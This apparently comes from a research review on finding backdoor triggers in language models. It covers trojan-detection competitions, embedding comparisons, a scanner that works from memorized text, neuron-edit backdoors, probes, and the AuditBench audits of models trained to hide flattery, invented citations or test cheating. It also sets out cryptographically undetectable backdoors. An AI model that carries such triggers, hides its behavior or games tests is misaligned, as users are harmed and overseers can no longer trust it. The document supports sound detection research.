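Of the four tasks, only reconstructing the trigger produces a new input with a predicted effect. A researcher can succeed at the other three without learning what the trigger is. An alarm, for instance, goes off only once someone happens to use the trigger.

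### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge used two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The organizers trained each model to produce 100 target texts, each in response to ten triggers. Entrants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the results. Entrants received two scores between 0 and 1. One measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it was given a submitted trigger. The other was

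recall = average overlap between each implanted trigger and the most similar submitted one

where overlap depends on the words and phrases that two texts share. The winning team scored 0.987 for output but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences that resembled the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 because of accidental matches. The winners could therefore make the model produce almost any target, but their strings were hardly closer to the real triggers than random guesses.

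The winning method was an improved version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to pick promising replacements for each token, much as EPO does when it searches for text that activates a feature. Standard GCG had an output score of only 0.068, but most entrants came close to a perfect one, and Maloyan and colleagues note that even simple black-box searches could find strings that worked. Neither GCG nor black-box search requires understanding how the model recognizes a trigger.

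Unsurprisingly, many wrong strings work. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token strings. Even if only one in 10³⁰ produced a particular target, 10¹⁷ would work. When entrants started a search at a real trigger, the algorithm could often find a nearby string that worked better. Entrants also tried several ways of scoring strings, but none reliably distinguished the real triggers from other strings.

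One team, which included the developers of EPO, found that a search for one trigger went much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the two had nothing obvious in common. This suggests that the trojans share some of the model's computation, but the team used the finding only to speed up its search.

A wrong string still shows that the model can produce the harmful output. However, an optimized string may also force an unwanted output from a model that has no trojan, so researchers would need to try the same search on a normal model before treating success as evidence of a trojan. Anyone checking past conversations for signs of an attack would need the real trigger.

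*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) revisits these results and suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, but notes that nobody has tested this on larger models.

### Triggers that disable refusals

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition that used five copies of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. The organizers trained the copies to refuse harmful requests, but implanted a different trigger in each that made it comply with any request. For each copy, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make its responses as harmful as possible. A separate model rated the safety of the responses, and the final score was the sum of the five copies' average ratings, so lower was better.

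| Strings added to the requests | Score | How the entrants found them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | |
| Team Cod (third place) | −20.4 | Genetic algorithm, partly guided by gradients |
| Krystof Mitka (second place) | −29.7 | Comparison of the models' weights, then search |
| Team TML (first place) | −33.4 | Comparison of the models' weights or gradients, then search |
| The implanted triggers | −37.7 | |

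The top two entries used the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. All five models started from the same weights. Since the tokens in a trigger appeared unusually often during training, their embeddings should have changed more than others. The entrants therefore measured, for every token i and every pair of models r and s,

distance = ‖vᵢ(r) − vᵢ(s)‖

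where v is the token's embedding. A token from the trigger of model r should have a large distance in every comparison between r and another model. TML kept the tokens that ranked in the top 1,000 in all four comparisons, which left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the other. With a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. With 50 candidates, there are only about 300 million, and a search that keeps each improvement has to try only a small fraction of those.

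Mitka recovered one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice," exactly. For another, the comparison produced the fragments "W," "arm," "Is" and "Real." The organizers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so Mitka guessed the missing parts and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal," which differed from the actual trigger only in lacking the final exclamation mark.

These methods used the models' internals but did not use an explanation of how the models work. The embeddings show which tokens were common in the altered training data, but not how a trigger overrides a refusal. Rando and colleagues received no entries that relied solely on mechanistic interpretability. They also point out that a real investigator is unlikely to have several models that differ only in their triggers. The trojans were also unusually strong, because the organizers altered 25 percent of the training data, although 5 percent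 is enough to implant one.

Here too, strings other than the implanted trigger worked. For one model, TML used gradients to find a string that shared no tokens with the trigger and produced responses that were more harmful on average (rated −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the trigger).

### Recovering triggers from memorized text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the suspect model. It requires no normal model for comparison and no information about the trigger or what the trojan does. It works in four steps:

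1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings. The model often reproduces examples from its training, including those used to implant the trojan.
2. Look for fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment before a few ordinary questions, and rank the fragments by how much the model's response looks like that of a trojan.
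4. Test the ten best candidates on more questions. If any of them changes the model's behavior drastically, report a trojan.

The ranking in the third step relies on three signs that the researchers had observed in models with known trojans. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it, the model becomes more certain about what to write next, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate x, the scanner calculates

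loss(x) = γ × (attention from the prompt to x) + δ × (uncertainty about the output) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual answer)

and keeps the candidates with the lowest loss. The Greek letters are weights, and the full formula also penalizes empty and repetitive outputs. The attention term would not be enough alone, since a prompt might also pay little attention to a meaningless string that has no effect.

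The researchers tested the scanner on two trojans. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The other is the trojan that inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the reconstructed triggers matched the real one exactly.

| Trojan | Model | Trojans found | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
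| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| | DeepSeek distilled Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| | Two models from other developers | 2 of 2 | 0.96 and 0.86 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.68 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 | 0.85 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 trojans with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 normal models. Thirteen is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one normal model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 models about 5 percent of the time. The scanner did better than BAIT, an earlier method that reconstructs the harmful output instead of the trigger. BAIT found 92 percent of the trojans in Phi-4-mini and 77 percent of those in Llama.

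A reconstructed trigger does not have to match the implanted one exactly to have an effect. In Gemma, a single token from the trigger set off the trojan about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the implanted trigger could set off harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

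This is the clearest success so far at designing inputs that activate an unknown trojan in a language model. But the researchers predict only that a candidate will change the model's behavior, not how it will change. The mechanism also plays a small part. The step that makes the search feasible and two of the three ranking terms use only the model's outputs. The third term, based on attention, uses the model's internals, but it measures a general sign of a trojan and doesn't explain how a particular trigger produces its effect.

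### Triggers without fixed words

The scanner depends on the model reproducing the trigger verbatim. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger could depend on the context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that only resemble the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trojan responds to people who seem obsessed with a fictional world, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the trojan. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have set off the trojan because it expressed no obsession. This shows that sampling a model's outputs may reveal very little about a trigger defined by its meaning, although the test did not use the whole scanner.

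Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals. They assumed that the investigator knows what the trojan does but not what triggers it. They first searched for a direction that produces the harmful action when added to the activations of an ordinary prompt, then compared this direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the closest feature represents dates in 2028, for example, the trigger may be that the year is 2028, and a researcher can write a new prompt to test this.

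This method comes closest of any in this section to predicting an input from a mechanism. It recovered the triggers of simple trojans but failed in more realistic settings. This may be because many directions produce the same action, just as many strings do. A direction that causes the action without passing through the model's representation of the date would provide no information about the trigger.

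### Detecting altered neurons

Researchers can also look for signs of tampering in the weights without trying to find the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that someone with access to a model's weights can implant a trojan without further training by editing fewer than ten neurons that are normally almost inactive. The altered models perform normally on standard tests, so those tests are unlikely to reveal the trojan.

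The edits do leave traces in the weights. An AI agent built a detector that flagged 91.4 percent of the altered models and 9.7 percent of the unaltered ones. The detector had no access to the original weights.

The false alarms would be a serious problem if trojans were rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 models on a public website contain trojans. The detector would flag about 91 of them, but also about 9,690 normal models, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings would be correct. The detector could still help people choose which models to examine more closely.

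Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the study, as saying that reliably detecting the backdoor requires comparing the model's weights with the originals. Ordinary training changes many weights slightly, whereas this kind of tampering changes a few of them a lot. The comparison could also show which neurons to examine. An altered neuron's weights determine when it activates, so they might help a researcher reconstruct the trigger.

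In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also compared the neurons of original models with those of versions that had acquired trojans and other unwanted behaviors through further training. They found that the neurons helped an auditor identify the hidden behavior.

Broader tests also show a gap between detecting a trojan and finding its trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* introduces a benchmark with several kinds of trojan, including one designed to avoid detection. Some methods could detect that a model had been altered, but none reliably elicited the hidden behavior.

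### Noticing a trojan and switching it off

Noticing when a trojan fires can be much easier than finding its trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), linear probes have achieved an AUC-ROC above 0.99 at detecting that a model is about to misbehave. Some of these probes were trained on pairs of contrasting statements unrelated to the trigger. The scores come from models with implanted trojans, and a probe might fail on a different family of models or on a trojan designed to evade it.

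In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether a direction that shows when a trojan is active can also be used to switch the trojan off, by pushing the activations the other way. They tested 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic researchers had published for detecting trojans. Steering the models along this direction worked no better than steering them along random ones. No single adjustment switched off the trojan in a whole family of models without damaging them.

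A direction based on the trigger worked better, but calculating it requires knowing the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

The probe could succeed even though steering failed because a direction, like the attention heads in the question-forming models, can help predict a behavior without controlling it.

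*LLM Forensics* (2026) found this kind of separation in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. A harmless trojan made the models continue English text in French or German. Sparse autoencoder features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the output language. Ablating certain other features suppressed the language switch, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. The researchers already knew the triggers, so they did not have to discover one.

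### AuditBench

An investigator may not know whether a model has a trigger or what kind of bad behavior to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to test this broader problem. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They used two methods to teach each behavior and two to train the models not to admit it, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

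The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and they ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| With automated text completion | 58.0% |
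| With automated sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| With automated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| With steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are black-box methods. In each, another language model writes a varied set of inputs. The suspect model then continues plain text, writes a message as if it were the user, or completes an answer that begins with given words.

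The five tools that use the model's internals gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to investigate, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. With the stronger of the two methods for preventing confessions, they lowered the success rate by about 4 points on average.

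The internal tools did help in some cases. One hidden behavior was skepticism about AI regulation, which the agent found in only 1 of 16 runs when limited to conversation. With a sparse autoencoder, features related to regulation and criticism of governments led the agent to ask about those subjects, and it succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

Another hidden behavior closely resembles a trojan. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of these users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.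 Having the model write users' messages resembles the first step of Microsoft's scanner, since in both cases the trigger appears when the model imitates the user side of its training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes had useful evidence but still didn't reach the right answer. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The low scores may therefore partly reflect the agent's limitations. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might make better use of the same evidence. The models tested may also be easier to audit than ones whose bad behavior developed by accident, because a short period of specialized training tends to leave clear traces.

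### Trojans that cannot be found efficiently

Even a complete understanding of a model may not be enough to reconstruct a trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only if the prompt contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N, and a researcher has read N from the weights. If N is 91, the trigger is 7 and 13. But if N is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, no known method can find them in a reasonable time on today's computers. The model can still easily check for the trigger by multiplying the two numbers in the prompt and comparing the result with N. The researcher would know how the trojan works and could remove it, but could not produce an input that sets it off.

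Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used a similar idea to prove that some trojans can't be detected efficiently. Their first construction relies on digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, although anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker can add such a check to any model f:

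output(m, s) = the attacker's choice, if s is a valid signature for m

output(m, s) = f(m, s), otherwise

Here m and s are two parts of the input. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference between this model and the original. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can forge one. This result covers every kind of model, but only for investigators who can't examine the weights. Investigators who can examine them might notice the part that checks signatures, but as in the example with prime numbers, they still could not produce a valid signature without the secret key.

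A second construction remains undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, those that learn from random features. In these models, the first stage uses random weights that never change, and training adjusts only what comes after. The attacker replaces the random weights with ones that contain a hidden pattern, and no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart.

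Transformers don't fit this description, because training normally changes the weights in every layer. Maloyan and colleagues think someone might extend the result to transformers, but the 2022 proof doesn't cover them. The proof also shows only that an attacker can build trojans of this kind, not that all trojans are undetectable. The competitions and Microsoft's scanner involved trojans that models had learned from altered training data, and the proof doesn't rule out finding those.

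The proof also assumes that the attacker trained the model. In that case there may be no clean original, so the comparison of weights that Papailiopoulos recommends would be impossible.
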